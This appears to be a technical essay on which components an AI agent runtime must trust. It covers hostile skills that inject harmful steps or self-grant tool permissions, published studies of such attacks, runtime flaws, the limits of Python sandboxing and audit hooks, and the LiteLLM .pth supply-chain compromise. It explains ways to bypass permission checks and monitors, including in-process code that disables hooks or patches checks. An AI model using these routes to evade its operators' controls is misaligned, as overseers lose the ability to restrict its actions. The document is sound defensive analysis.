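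Model output is only a request, so a claim by the model that the supervisor has already approved a message has no effect. The model doesn't need to handle credentials because the runtime supplies them. In 2024, Patil and colleagues proposed a similar design that put a dummy key in the prompt so that the model never saw the real one.

Hostile text can still change what the agent tries to do. Some other designs derive the agent's plan from trusted input alone, so a document it reads later can't redirect it. Agent libOS doesn't require a trusted plan, and Zhang accepts that injected text may provoke repeated requests that the runtime refuses, use up the budget, or lead to a harmful action that the permissions allow.

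### How they get back into the base

An excluded component becomes part of the trusted computing base again when its output determines whether an action goes ahead. This can happen through a convenience feature that nobody thinks of as part of security.

A skill can become part of the trusted computing base through its metadata. The *Specification* for Agent Skills, an open format that several products share, includes an optional `allowed-tools` field, which lists tools that are "pre-approved to run". The *Specification* labels the field experimental and states that support varies, so the same skill file can be inside the base in one product and outside it in another.

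Claude Code honours the field, so the model can use the listed tools without asking permission for the rest of the turn in which someone invokes the skill. Anthropic says that a skill can grant itself broad access this way, and advises users to review the field in any skill that comes with a code repository. Claude Code applies the field even in a non-interactive run inside a folder that the user has never marked as trusted.

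A skill can contain shell commands that Claude Code runs before the model reads the skill, inserting their output into the text. Claude Code normally refuses to run such a command unless a permission rule allows it, but the skill's own `allowed-tools` field can supply that permission. A hostile skill can therefore grant permission for its own command, which runs before the model could refuse it. If the trusted computing base is meant to ensure that no command runs without the user's or the company's permission, it then includes every skill in every repository the staff open, along with everyone who can edit one.

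An organisation can block this route. Rules that deny a command or require a prompt for it override the field. An administrator can also make Claude Code ignore the field in personal and repository skills, and can turn off the embedded shell commands. Claude Code never runs those commands on a user's own machine when the skill comes from a claude.ai account. The setting that makes Claude Code ignore the field works only in recent versions, so these settings are worth checking after upgrades.

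Agent libOS also has a limited form of pre-approval for agent images, which are saved starting states that include a prompt, a table of tools and sometimes a folder of files. When an agent starts from an image package the operator has accepted, the runtime may grant the file permissions the package declares, but only over a fresh private copy of that folder. Zhang calls this a narrow exception in the trusted computing base. An attacker who got such a package accepted could give the agent full control of the package's own files, but not of anything that existed before.

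A classifier becomes part of the trusted computing base again when its verdict replaces permission. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews calls that would otherwise wait for the user's approval. This may well be sensible. Metere argues that people who face too many prompts end up approving all of them, and a good classifier could easily do better than a person who has stopped reading. But the classifier is a model judging text that an attacker may have written, and an operator who uses it this way has to list it as trusted.

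Model output can also influence what gets approved through the human approver. In Metere's design, an approval request contains the operation, its arguments and the agent's own reasoning. The operation and arguments determine what will happen, but the reasoning is whatever text the model generated. If a supervisor approves a request because that text reads "routine repair request, no personal data included", the model's output has determined the decision. The operator can prevent this by having the runtime build the approval screen from the actual request, including the recipient and full text, and either omit the agent's explanation or clearly label it as the agent's. When an approved request resumes in Agent libOS, the runtime checks again that the process, resource and arguments are the ones the person approved.

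An agent can also give itself permission to act if it can edit the file that contains the rules for approving actions. Metere specifies that the policy document must be out of the model's reach.

### Classifiers that cannot grant permission

Agent libOS can use a classifier to help with approval requests without relying on its verdict. The feature is off by default. In "shadow" mode, the runtime records what would have happened without changing any decisions.

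In the stronger modes, the runtime can automatically refuse a request only for violations on a closed list, which fixed rules detect. It can automatically grant a request only through what Zhang calls the canary path, named after the engineering practice of trying a change on a few cases first. The grant is a single-use capability for one exact operation, which expires quickly and can't be passed on by the agent. The operation must come from a fixed catalogue of low-risk operations that read or compare data, and all of the operator's conditions must already hold without relying on the classifier.

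Zhang's classifier reports findings from a fixed list, along with its confidence and how unusual the input looks, and it may abstain. Its report has no field for a general "allow" or "deny". A finding can block a canary grant or send the request to a person, but it can't permanently refuse a request, change a label, raise a task's ceiling or substitute for an unmet condition. A veto therefore blocks only the automatic permission, and a person can still approve the request. Before issuing a grant, the runtime rereads the pending request, the permissions, the labels and the budget in case any has changed.

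If an attacker with complete control of this classifier stops it from raising findings, some low-risk reads go ahead without a person seeing them, but those reads have already met every other condition. If the attacker makes it object to everything, people get more review requests. The classifier is therefore outside the trusted computing base for both of the support agent's properties. It would be inside the base for a promise that a person sees every suspicious read, and an operator who wants to make that promise should leave the canary path off.

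### Harm within permissions

The support agent can send a customer a false answer, an insulting one or a promise of a refund that the company never offers. The message passes every check because it goes to the right address and contains only that customer's data. A sceptic may therefore object that keeping the model outside the trusted computing base does little for the customer if an attacker's text can trigger such a message.

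The objection is correct, and Zhang accepts it. The runtime limits what an agent can affect but doesn't establish that its actions are sensible. But a trusted computing base is defined relative to a stated property. If that property is "customers receive accurate answers", the base includes the model and the skills that shape its answers, because nothing else in the system produces or checks those answers. An operator who wants to promise accuracy must either rely on components that nobody can verify in advance or add an independent check, such as a staff member who reads each reply.

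An operator who can't prevent such harm can still limit it. Patil and colleagues consider an assistant that sends a sensitive email to the wrong person instead of emailing the user's boss. They propose letting people judge an action after seeing its result and undo it if necessary. For example, the runtime can make deleting an email reversible by saving a copy first. For actions that nobody can undo, they propose limiting the possible damage in advance. A user might let an assistant read email but not send it, or accept the risk that it sends a pizza to the wrong address but deny it access to the bank account.

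Metere would save human approval for actions that the runtime can't reverse on its own, which fits well with this. People then see fewer prompts, and those they see deserve attention. Agent libOS offers less help with undoing actions. Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint doesn't recall emails it has sent since, and the runtime doesn't take compensating actions. Instead, it requires extra authority and single-use human approval for Git operations that it classes as destructive.

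For the support agent, the company could hold each reply for ten minutes so that staff can cancel it, and give the agent no permission to issue refunds. The agent then couldn't issue a refund even if a hostile skill made it promise one.

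## What tests of agent runtimes show about the boundary

An operator can safely leave skills and model output out of the trusted computing base only if the components inside it refuse the requests they should. A hostile skill may lead the agent to request something harmful. The design allows for this and relies on the permission check to refuse anything the operator hasn't authorised. If that check is faulty or missing, the trusted base itself has failed. Published tests of agent runtimes include both misled agents and failed checks, sometimes in a single total, although the two problems need different remedies.

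### Agent libOS against simpler designs

Zhang tested Agent libOS on 33 scripted tasks. Each has a fixed plan of actions and a list of allowed and forbidden effects. No language model takes part, so the same plan can run under several designs. The tasks cover files, the shell, approval requests, agent memory, saved images, skills, generated tools, remote services, Git and the flow of labelled data, among other things.

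For comparison, he ran the same plans under three deliberately simple designs: a direct wrapper around each tool, a wrapper that prompts for confirmation, and a filter based on tool category. He also ran Agent libOS with one protection removed at a time.

| Design | Unauthorised effects, out of all effects carried out | Permitted effects wrongly refused | Tasks that passed the safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
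| Full Agent libOS | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 | 33 of 33 |
| Without approval at the enforcement point | 0 of 118 | 0 of 118 | 33 of 33 |
| Without namespace isolation | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 | 31 of 33 |
| Without attenuation on fork | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 | 32 of 33 |
| Direct tool wrapper | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 | 13 of 33 |
| Confirmation wrapper | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 | 13 of 33 |
| Tool-category filter | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 | 13 of 33 |

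The confirmation wrapper and the direct wrapper each let through 20 unauthorised effects and passed the safety check on 13 tasks. The confirmation wrapper's fraction in the first column is lower, at 31% against 69%, only because it also carried out 44 permitted effects, while the direct wrapper carried out 9. On these tasks, asking for confirmation in a wrapper prevented no more harm than not asking. This supports Zhang's case for putting the check next to the resource, though only in comparison with a wrapper he built to be simple.

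The direct wrapper also completed 30 of the 33 tasks, so a developer who tested only task completion would have noticed little wrong with it.

Two of the removals show that the protection had been blocking unauthorised effects. Two effects got through without namespace isolation, which keeps each agent process's stored memory separate, and one got through without attenuation on fork, which limits the authority a child agent can receive.

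Removing approval at the enforcement point produced no unauthorised effects because no scripted request depended on approval alone to stop it. The admission rule requires every condition to hold, so removing one lets a forbidden request through only if the request already meets all the others. The result therefore doesn't show that approval is unnecessary. A real operator may well have requests that only approval would stop. For example, an agent may hold a capability to overwrite a report on the condition that a person agrees each time. These tests don't measure how well approval works in such cases.

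Zhang wrote both the runtime and the tests, and he says the results apply only to the cases he checked. The result of 0 of 119 does not give a failure rate for real use, because the 119 effects are not a random sample of what an attacker might try. The simple designs leave out protections on purpose, so their scores are weak evidence about commercial products that use wrappers.

The boundaries Zhang lists for the suite do not include a hostile startup module, which is the most important limit for an operator choosing which modules to load. He assumes in his threat model that accepted modules are trustworthy, so the zero in the first row is not evidence that a hostile one would be harmless.

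Zhang also ran 12 trials with a real model, three each in software maintenance, browser work, research and data analysis. The browser and research tasks included injected instructions. All 12 trials passed the safety checks and completed the work. The results are encouraging, but they come from a few trials with one model configuration, again on tasks he designed.

### Skills that mislead the agent

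*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when they use a hostile third-party skill for an ordinary request. A user might ask for a status email or a transcript, and the skill for that job adds a harmful step that looks like part of the routine.

The benchmark has 91 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones. Ten of the malicious tasks use skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace, that had each been downloaded many times. The researchers made the other 81 by adding harmful behaviour to popular, legitimate skills. Everything ran in a sandbox with fake credentials and simulated recipients, so they could let an attack succeed and record it.

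In the first test, each of eight models had a minimal set of tools, with no agent product around it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 17 of 91 attacks succeeding against it, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did worst, with 75. Models often finished the user's task correctly while also carrying out the harmful step. In one case the agent sent an email with a hidden extra recipient. In others it sent part of a transcript to an outside address, or wrote a configuration file that could influence later sessions.

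The researchers then ran some of the models inside full agent products. For Sonnet, successful attacks rose from 17 with the minimal tools to 33 in Claude Code, and explicit blocks and refusals rose from 30 to 56. Both rose because far fewer runs ended with neither. Among the runs that ended in one or the other, the attack succeeded in 36% with the minimal tools and 37% in Claude Code. For the smaller Claude Haiku, it succeeded in 96% in both settings. So on these counts, Claude Code mostly brought the models to the harmful step more often and made little difference to how often they resisted it. Zhuang and colleagues are more favourable to the product, and describe Sonnet's extra refusals as more active defence.

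Sonnet's caution also had a cost. With the minimal tools it refused five of the 50 harmless tasks, which no other model did.

*AgentTrap* can't show how common these attacks are, because the researchers balanced the tasks across 16 kinds of harm instead of matching the mix found in the marketplace. Zhuang and colleagues also warn that each result reflects the whole set-up, not just the model. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models tested, also judged the cases that fixed checks couldn't settle. The researchers consider their OpenClaw results unreliable because it was unstable with the models they paired it with. Newer models may do better.

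The sandbox deliberately allowed harmful actions inside the simulation, so the model was often the only thing that could stop them. The results therefore aren't evidence that a permission check failed. Instead, *AgentTrap* tests the reason for excluding the model and its skills from the trusted base. If an operator's guarantee had depended on the model noticing a hostile skill, even the best model tested would have broken it in 17 of 91 cases.

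A runtime like Agent libOS would treat the three example attacks differently. It would refuse the email with the hidden recipient, because it checks every recipient of a message. It would probably allow the configuration file if the agent wrote it in its own workspace, where the agent is allowed to write. Later agents might then follow the file's instructions, but their requests would still have to pass the same checks.

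Whether the transcript stays confidential depends on how the operator lets skills run their scripts. In *AgentTrap*, a helper script bundled with the skill prepared the outgoing data. If the operator lets such a script run through the shell with network access, it can send the transcript without making a request to the runtime. The script is then part of the trusted base for confidentiality, though the skill's text is not.

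### Checks that are missing or never run

In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced the source code of 11 open-source agents and found 1,566 possible routes from a skill's text to operations that affect the computer. They then generated test skills containing unique markers and checked whether a marker reached one of these sensitive operations. They counted a route as a vulnerability only if the marker arrived and they separately confirmed a harmful effect.

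The tests confirmed 104 vulnerabilities, with at least one in every agent. Of these, 49 let a skill's author choose a command for the agent to run, 27 disclosed files, 22 changed files, five sent network requests to a destination the author chose, and one ran injected code.

The results depend heavily on the test settings. Ten of the 11 agents ran without a sandbox, and the other, DB-GPT, kept its built-in isolation for running code. No agent asked a person for approval before acting. Eight have a configurable approval system, which Wang and colleagues set to its most permissive mode, and the other three have no such system in the mode tested. They chose these settings because people who want an agent to work unattended typically approve everything in advance, and because none of the 11 turns on a sandbox by default.

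It is debatable whether all 104 cases are vulnerabilities, because a skill is supposed to tell an agent what to do, and a user who has switched off approvals has arguably agreed to the result. The researchers count a case as a failure when nobody has validated the skill's content for the operation, the user hasn't consented to that kind of use, and the runtime can no longer identify the content as coming from a skill. Whether or not one accepts that definition, the 104 cases show that these products put no effective barrier between a skill and the computer when they run this way.

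In a second experiment, which is more informative about the boundary, the researchers retried the 89 vulnerabilities in the eight agents with configurable approvals, using the strictest settings that worked without a person present. In 40 cases, the agent's records showed that the control had blocked the operation. In 18, the attack didn't recur, but nothing showed that a control had stopped it. The remaining 31 still worked.

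In the 40 blocked cases, the exclusion worked as intended because the runtime blocked the agent after the skill misled it. The 18 cases are uninformative because a language model may take a different route each time, so Wang and colleagues are right not to credit the controls for them.

The 31 that survived have two causes. In nine, the operator's policy covered the action but the runtime never checked it. Six were in Kimi Code CLI, which accepts a user's rules for denying operations but never loads them, so the permission check uses an empty list. The other three were in OpenClaw, where the default way of running local commands skips the approval settings. In both products, the settings file would look correct to an operator who read it.

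In the other 22 cases, the check worked but didn't cover the operation. OpenClaw accounts for 19, because its approval settings apply to commands and not to the tools that read and write files. A separate setting that keeps those tools inside the workspace is off by default. Hermes Agent and Qwen Code had one case each, in which the policy blocked a tool by name but the product could still start another program internally, beyond the point where it checks. The last case was in Pi Coding Agent, where the researchers had adapted an example extension that blocks commands and file changes but not file reads.

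Whether these 22 count as failures of the trusted base depends on which security guarantee the runtime is meant to provide. OpenClaw's approval settings could enforce a guarantee about commands without preventing files from leaving the machine. In the Hermes and Qwen cases, the check is placed around the tool rather than next to the resource, an arrangement Zhang criticises in wrappers. Reading files was the weakest point overall, with 14 of the second experiment's 20 file-disclosure vulnerabilities surviving.

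The results vary too much between products to support a general conclusion about approvals. None of the 26 vulnerabilities in OpenCode, Cline and Mistral Vibe remained under the strict settings, while 22 of OpenClaw's 24 did. The raw counts are also a poor way to rank the products, because the researchers counted each route through the code separately. They used only one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

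Wang and colleagues also pasted the text of each hostile skill into an ordinary user message, and only 33 of the 104 attacks worked. They attribute much of the difference to how products present installed skills. OpenClaw, for instance, instructs the model to read a matching skill and follow it. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. The researchers selected the 104 attacks because they had already succeeded as installed skills, and did not rerun them in that form. Some would probably have failed on a second run even as installed skills.

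None of the 11 products could distinguish a user's instructions from a skill's when about to act. Three did use the skill origin of something, but only to approve more actions. Qwen Code, for example, automatically approves the tools in a skill's `allowed-tools` list, as Claude Code does.

### Flaws in the runtime's own code

A runtime can also fail when no skill is involved. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied security flaws that OpenClaw's developers had disclosed. (The lead author, Zhengsong Zhang of the University at Buffalo, did not write Agent libOS.) OpenClaw published 602 advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026. The researchers recovered the vulnerable source code for 446 of them, of which 12 were critical and 134 high in severity.

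The largest group, with 77 advisories, covered flaws that let someone bypass an authorisation check. Another 31 covered flaws that let a request reach outside its permitted folder, and 30 covered flaws that let an attacker insert commands. In 15, the runtime followed a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, so a check on the visible path could pass while the operation took place elsewhere.

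An otherwise correct check can fail if it runs at the wrong time. Zhang and colleagues describe a runtime that runs a skill's setup code before its permission check, so the damage is done before the runtime refuses permission. They give this as an illustration and don't report how many advisories fit it, but they count ten of a related kind, in which something changes between the check and the action. Agent libOS is designed to close that gap by checking again immediately before it calls a provider.

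These are flaws in trusted components. Zhang and colleagues note that every stage of such a runtime, from building the prompt to checking permissions, has the same privileges on the computer, so nothing inside the runtime limits the damage from a fault in one stage. An attacker may reach such a flaw through a hostile skill, but a better model or a more careful choice of skills would not fix it.

The researchers also tested whether automatic source code scanners could find such flaws. Using their standard rules, two widely used scanners flagged 22% and 14% of the 217 advisories set aside for testing. With rules written for agent runtimes, they flagged 67% and 75%. This measure is generous because it counts a warning anywhere in a file that the developers later repaired as a success. When the researchers ran the new rules on all of OpenClaw and examined 50 warnings by hand, only six pointed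 to real flaws. A developer could use the rules to decide where to look, but would spend most of the time dismissing false alarms.

All of this comes from one product. A large number of advisories may also mean that many people are looking for flaws and the developers publish what they find, so a runtime with no advisories isn't necessarily safer.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

If a skill misleads the agent into doing something the agent's permissions allow, the permission check has worked as the operator configured it. The remedy is to narrow the permissions or require a person's approval for the most important actions. For the support agent, that could mean removing its access to a shared folder it rarely needs. Uninstalling the skill is sensible too, but another hostile skill or a hostile email could exploit the same permissions. A model that resists more attacks makes this happen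 less often but doesn't limit what a successful attack can reach.

If the runtime has no check for an operation, tightening the existing policy won't restrict that operation. In the second experiment, OpenClaw's approval settings were already at their strictest, but they didn't cover its file tools. Developers need to put the check at a point that every route to the resource passes through, and Wang and colleagues recommend controls at such points that inspect the actual arguments and file paths. Until that check exists, an operator can restrict the whole agent from outside, for example by running it under an account that can't read files the agent shouldn't access.

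When a runtime has a check but never runs it, the developers have to fix the bug. Operators can't solve the problem by adding rules, because the runtime doesn't enforce them. Until they can install the corrected version, they can rely on a barrier that doesn't depend on the faulty code, such as NemoClaw's sandbox. They then have to trust the sandbox too, but an attacker has to get past both the runtime and the sandbox.

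Operators can test for the last two failures themselves. They can choose a harmless action that the policy forbids, such as reading a dummy file outside the workspace, and request it through every tool that might allow it. The runtime should refuse and record the refusal. If the action succeeds, a check is missing or isn't running. If the action doesn't happen and no refusal is recorded, the test is inconclusive, because the model may not have called the tool. The test is worth repeating after every upgrade.

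## Why a Python module loaded at startup cannot be confined

A hostile startup module runs in the same process as the runtime's checks and can change them, so it doesn't have to get its requests past them as a hostile skill does. Python has no dependable way to stop a module from changing the checks, although several capable programmers have tried to build one.

### What importing does

Importing a Python module runs its code. The first time a program imports a module, Python finds the file, compiles it, creates an empty module object, adds that object to a table called `sys.modules`, and executes the file's top-level code, which is everything outside function bodies. A function definition only creates the function for later use, but most other statements take effect immediately. Later imports reuse the module in the table without running it again.

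If the module belongs to a package, Python first runs the package's `__init__.py`, so importing one small helper can run a lot of other code. If the import fails partway, Python doesn't undo what the code has already done.

Imported code has the same access as the process that imports it. It can read credentials from the process's environment variables, open any file the process's operating-system account can open, and start a thread that keeps working after the import has finished. A bad module can therefore do harm even if the runtime never calls its functions.

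Python also gives modules no private memory. Here are three short files:

```python
# limits.py
MAX_ATTACHMENTS = 3

# nice_dates.py
import limits
limits.MAX_ATTACHMENTS = 300

def format_date(d):
    return d.strftime("%d %B %Y")

# main.py
import limits
import nice_dates
print(limits.MAX_ATTACHMENTS)
```

Running `main.py` prints 300. The main program never called `format_date`, and `limits.py` still contains 3, so a reviewer of that file would find nothing wrong.

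If `main.py` had copied the number into its own variable before importing `nice_dates`, the copy would have stayed at 3 unless `nice_dates` looked up the main program in `sys.modules` and changed the copy too. Python programmers mark a name as private by starting it with an underscore, but the interpreter doesn't enforce this convention. The same kind of assignment can replace a function, so a module could swap a permission check for one that approves everything.

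### What a startup module can do in Agent libOS

Agent libOS builds its managers and providers, loads the startup modules, handles anything the previous run left unfinished, and only then opens for work. According to Zhang, a module may register tools, agent images, system calls, provider hooks and startup hooks. A system call here is an operation that generated code can request from the runtime, and a hook is a function that the runtime calls at a set moment. Startup hooks run just before the runtime opens.

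Because of this order, module code is already in the process when the runtime determines what happened to interrupted operations. Suppose the previous run crashed while sending a payment that a person had given single-use permission for. If the runtime finds that the payment was not sent, it may restore the permission. A hostile module could make a sent payment appear unsent, and the agent could then pay twice.

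An agent can't load a startup module itself. An agent image may list the modules it needs, but the runtime won't start the image unless the operator has already loaded those exact versions.

Loading a module enlarges the trusted computing base even though it gives no agent a capability, because capabilities restrict only agent processes and a module isn't one. If the module's code opens a file with Python's ordinary `open` function, the runtime receives no request, so it doesn't check for a capability, wait for approval or write to the audit log. Zhang acknowledges that the runtime can't observe what host code does when it bypasses these operations.

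Whether the runtime checks a tool that a module registers depends on how the author wrote it. One module supplied with Agent libOS adds interactive terminal sessions. Its tools require the same authorisation from the runtime as any other shell access, so an agent without that authorisation can't open a terminal. Another author might write a similar tool that calls the operating system directly. Any agent able to call that tool could then run commands, even without a shell capability. The runtime's records would correctly show that no agent had gained a permission, but that wouldn't help the operator detect the bypass. An honest author could make this mistake by not knowing the runtime's conventions.

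An operator may also mistake the limits of the registration interface for limits on the module. In Agent libOS, for example, the interface gives modules no way to change the policy for the optional classifiers. This prevents an honest author from changing the policy by accident, but a module's code can still find the policy in the process's memory and change it.

### Taking functions away from untrusted code

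One way to try to limit what imported code can do is to run it in a reduced version of Python, without the functions that open files or start programs. Python once included two modules for this. `rexec` ran code with a smaller set of built-in functions and its own version of `import`. `Bastion` wrapped an object so that the restricted code could reach only the object's approved methods.

The rexec and Bastion modules both relied on the interpreter hiding certain attributes that lead from an ordinary object to Python's internals. Python 2.2 introduced a new kind of class that opened more routes to those internals. Nobody volunteered to close them, so Python's developers disabled both modules in version 2.3, in 2003, and later dropped them from Python 3.

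Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, made another attempt with pysandbox. As Stinner (2011) explained in *Python jails*, it ran untrusted code in a new, empty namespace, which is the set of names that code can refer to. It let the code use only the built-in functions on an allowed list and blocked access to a list of object attributes. Stinner hoped to add pysandbox to Python once it was safe and stable. As a first step, he proposed a dictionary type that code couldn't modify, but the proposal failed.

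Stinner (2013) told the other developers in *The pysandbox project is broken* that, after three years, he considered the project "broken by design". Several of them had warned him that the design was unsafe, but he wrote that he had needed to experience it himself to be convinced. In a follow-up message, he said he had given up on sandboxing Python altogether.

Python code is hard to confine because it can inspect much of its own program. Starting from a number, code can look up the number's class, then the ancestor that all classes share, and then that ancestor's other descendants, some of which can do things the sandbox was supposed to prevent. Code can also use the traceback from an error to reach the variables of the function that failed. A blocklist has to include every such route, because an attacker needs only one. And a new version of Python can add routes that didn't exist when the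 list was written, as happened to `rexec`.

Stricter restrictions don't solve the problem. In *PEP 578*, a Python design document, Dower (2018) says that every past attempt to sandbox CPython, the standard version of Python, has failed. The general reason he gives is that a sandbox has to deny untrusted code the same functions that Python needs for its own work. For example, untrusted code can misuse the function that turns text into executable code, but Python needs that function to import a module from its source file. Removing it breaks these imports, and if it remains anywhere, untrusted code has too many indirect ways to reach it.

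Stinner had also noted in an earlier discussion, *Add a frozendict builtin type*, that the sandbox couldn't limit how much memory the code used, and that switching it on affected every running thread, not just the untrusted one. Agent libOS runs its agents in a pool of threads, so restrictions meant for one module could interfere with the managers that check permissions.

In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Nick Coghlan (2013), another core developer, gives some reason to doubt that a better-funded team would succeed where pysandbox, largely one person's project, failed. He wrote that the only sandboxes he even remotely trusted were those provided by the underlying platform, such as SELinux, a set of access controls in Linux. He pointed to the many vulnerabilities found in Java's virtual machine, and thought that even Lua, a much smaller language than Python, was hard to secure from inside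 the process. The pysandbox project page now advises running Python inside a sandbox instead of putting a sandbox inside Python.

Even a perfect sandbox of this type would suit a startup module poorly. An empty namespace works for code that takes in some numbers and returns an answer, but a startup module has to receive working parts of the runtime and hand back functions for the runtime to call later. Any object passed in either direction could give the module a way out. The operator could wrap each object in a restricted stand-in, but the sandbox's security would then depend on someone getting every stand-in right.

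### Audit hooks

Python 3.8 introduced audit hooks, which Dower proposed in the same document. Before certain operations, such as importing a module, opening a file or connecting to a network address, the interpreter calls each hook with the name of the event and some details. The hook can log the event, stop the operation by raising an error, or end the process. Python has no official function for removing a hook.

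Dower states that the proposal is not sandboxing and gives detection as its main purpose. Because it resembles Anderson's reference monitor, an operator might still try to use it as one, for example by adding a hook that refuses any network connection from the ticketing module except to the ticketing server.

A hook written in Python is an object in the process's memory, so malicious code in the same process can disable or bypass it. A hook written in C and installed before the interpreter starts is harder to defeat, but the operator must also remove or closely watch features that let Python code write to arbitrary memory. The best known is `ctypes`, a standard module for calling C libraries.

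The hooks also receive no event for many harmful actions. The design covers changes to class attributes but not an ordinary assignment to a module constant, so the change from 3 to 300 would raise no event. Dower mentions that insertions into `sys.modules` raise no event either. A module could replace another module's function in this way without opening a file or making a network connection, and the runtime would later call the replacement during normal operation.

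Stinner, writing on Python's bug tracker as vstinner (2021), reported that the organisers of a security competition had built a challenge around a sandbox made from audit hooks. Python's security team then received several reports of problems, which he put down to a misunderstanding of what the hooks were for.

Audit hooks are still useful. If a bug makes a harmless module connect to an unexpected address, a log entry helps the operator notice. Dower argues that early prevention tends to push intruders towards methods that are harder to detect, so recording their activity without blocking it may serve the defender better. That is a reasonable view of monitoring, but a log is weak evidence when the intruder controls the process that writes it. The operator should at least send each entry to another machine as it is written.

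### Several interpreters in one process

CPython can run several interpreters in one process, each with its own `sys.modules` and its own copy of every module written in Python. If `nice_dates` ran in one interpreter and the main program in another, the main program would print 3. Python 3.14 added a standard module for creating these subinterpreters, so this separation is easier to use now than it was in Stinner's day.

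Running a module in a subinterpreter protects well against accidents but not against malice, because subinterpreters share one process and therefore the same operating-system account, open files and memory. In Agent libOS's default configuration, a module in a subinterpreter could open the database file and add a capability for any agent without touching the main interpreter's objects.

Subinterpreters can make monitoring harder. Dower specifies that a hook added from Python code applies only to the interpreter where it was added, so it would miss the module's actions in another interpreter. Only hooks added from C cover every interpreter.

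Subinterpreters also don't suit startup modules very well. A startup module registers functions that the runtime calls directly, and subinterpreters can't freely share functions or most other objects. Zhang would have to redesign the interface so that the runtime and the module exchanged messages. The operator could then run the module in a separate process, with a boundary that the operating system can enforce.

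### Scanning the source

A scanner checks a module's source for forbidden calls before the module runs. This avoids having to restrain running code, but the scanner must predict from the text what the code will do.

Python makes that prediction difficult. A program can assemble a function's name from pieces of text, store code in an encoded form, or download it after startup. It can also include a compiled extension, which contains no Python source to read. Dower says there is no feasible way yet to determine in general whether an operation is safe. His document also describes a hook that can inspect each code file as Python opens it, but a program can bypass the hook by passing text straight to Python's `exec` function.

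Telling legitimate startup modules from malicious ones is a harder problem for the operator, because both do much the same things. The ticketing module has to read a password, open a network connection and send customers' text through it. The operator can't forbid these actions without rejecting every useful module, but a rule that permits them also accepts a module that sends the text to a second address. That module may differ from the legitimate one by a single line in a settings file.

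Agent libOS scans the TypeScript tools that agents write, and Deno's restrictions still apply to anything the scan misses. A Python module loaded at startup runs without any such restrictions.

A scan can still show a reviewer where to look first, and it catches careless mistakes such as a password left in the code. An operator who finds a block of encoded text in a module for formatting dates has good reason to reject it. A clean result is much less informative, because an attacker can run the same scanner before publishing.

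### Dependencies and startup files

A startup module usually imports other people's code. The ticketing module might be 200 lines long and use a library for web requests, which uses several more for tasks such as encryption and handling character sets. All of this code runs in the runtime's process with the same powers as the module, so an operator who has read only the module's 200 lines has read a small part of what will run.

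The author's choice of library doesn't completely determine which code runs, either, because Python loads the first match in its list of search folders. Dower mentions a common accident in which a developer names a script `random.py`, later tries to import Python's own `random` module, and may get the script instead. An attacker can exploit this by putting a file with the library's name in an earlier folder, without changing the search settings.

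Python can run code that a program never imports. When Python starts normally, it looks for `.pth` files in the folder that holds installed packages. These files mainly add folders to the list Python searches for modules, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`. Any installed package can supply a `.pth` file, and Python processes it before running the user's program.

Dower designed the audit hooks with this danger in mind. He rejected a suggestion to put the auditing functions in a separate module because one line in a `.pth` file could replace that module with a dummy that reports nothing. He put them in `sys` instead, which is much harder to replace without breaking the program.

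An installed package can run code each time the runtime starts, even if nobody has imported it for a year. Every package in the runtime's Python environment is therefore part of the trusted computing base and belongs in the operator's inventory, whether or not the runtime or its modules use it. Agent libOS checks the hash of a startup module with Python code, but a `.pth` file runs before that code and could alter the check. An audit hook that the runtime adds from Python is also installed too late to detect what the file did.

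The simplest precaution is to give the runtime its own environment and install only the packages it needs. This doesn't confine the packages, but it leaves operators with fewer to trust.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

Attackers used a startup file of this kind against LiteLLM, an open-source package that many agent systems depend on. LiteLLM routes a program's requests to models from different companies through one interface, so a process that uses it is likely to hold the keys to several paid services. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) cites a figure of 95 million downloads in the month before the attack.

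The attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public Python package index. In version 1.82.7, the harmful code was in a proxy server file and ran only when a program imported it. Version 1.82.8 added a `.pth` file. According to a bug report that Coopersmith (2026) forwarded to a security mailing list in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, this file ran a credential-stealing script whenever the Python interpreter started. Willison (2026) points out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing this version was enough to trigger the attack, even if nobody imported LiteLLM.

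Version 1.82.8 appeared at 10:52 UTC on 24 March, according to FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported it to PyPI. Integrity360's *when security scanners become the weapon* says that FutureSearch discovered the problem at 11:48 and that PyPI blocked downloads at 13:38. Version 1.82.8 was therefore available for 2 hours and 46 minutes, and version 1.82.7 for somewhat longer because the attackers had published it first.

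At the previous month's average rate, people and automated systems would have downloaded LiteLLM about 365,000 times in 2 hours and 46 minutes, which shows how far a popular package can spread before anyone has time to react. The figure is not an estimate of the number of victims, because many downloads would have been of older versions and one machine may download a package repeatedly.

The quick discovery owed a lot to luck. Integrity360 reports that the `.pth` file accidentally started an ever-growing number of processes, which crashed FutureSearch's system. A more careful attacker would probably have gone unnoticed for longer. FutureSearch added the quieter version, 1.82.7, to its warning only at 12:30, after it had found the other version.

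The attackers also flooded the public report on GitHub with automated comments and used a maintainer's account to close it as "not planned". An operator who checked the project's page then could easily have concluded that there was nothing to worry about.

LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in its build process, according to the company's summary quoted in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. If so, the attackers got in through the scanner, and the maintainers had not turned hostile. Correctly judging the maintainers to be honest would not have protected an operator who installed either version that morning.

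The same summary says that customers using the official Docker image were not affected, because the image pins its dependency versions and didn't use the compromised packages. On 30 March, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced version 1.83.0, built by a new process with isolated environments and stricter checks before release.

Restricting an agent's permissions would not have stopped this attack. If an operator had installed version 1.82.8 in the environment that runs Agent libOS, the script would have started before the runtime did, without needing an agent, a capability or an accepted startup module. This script targeted credentials, but code that starts that early could also have edited the capabilities in the database or replaced the function that checks them.

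### Whose code belongs in this position

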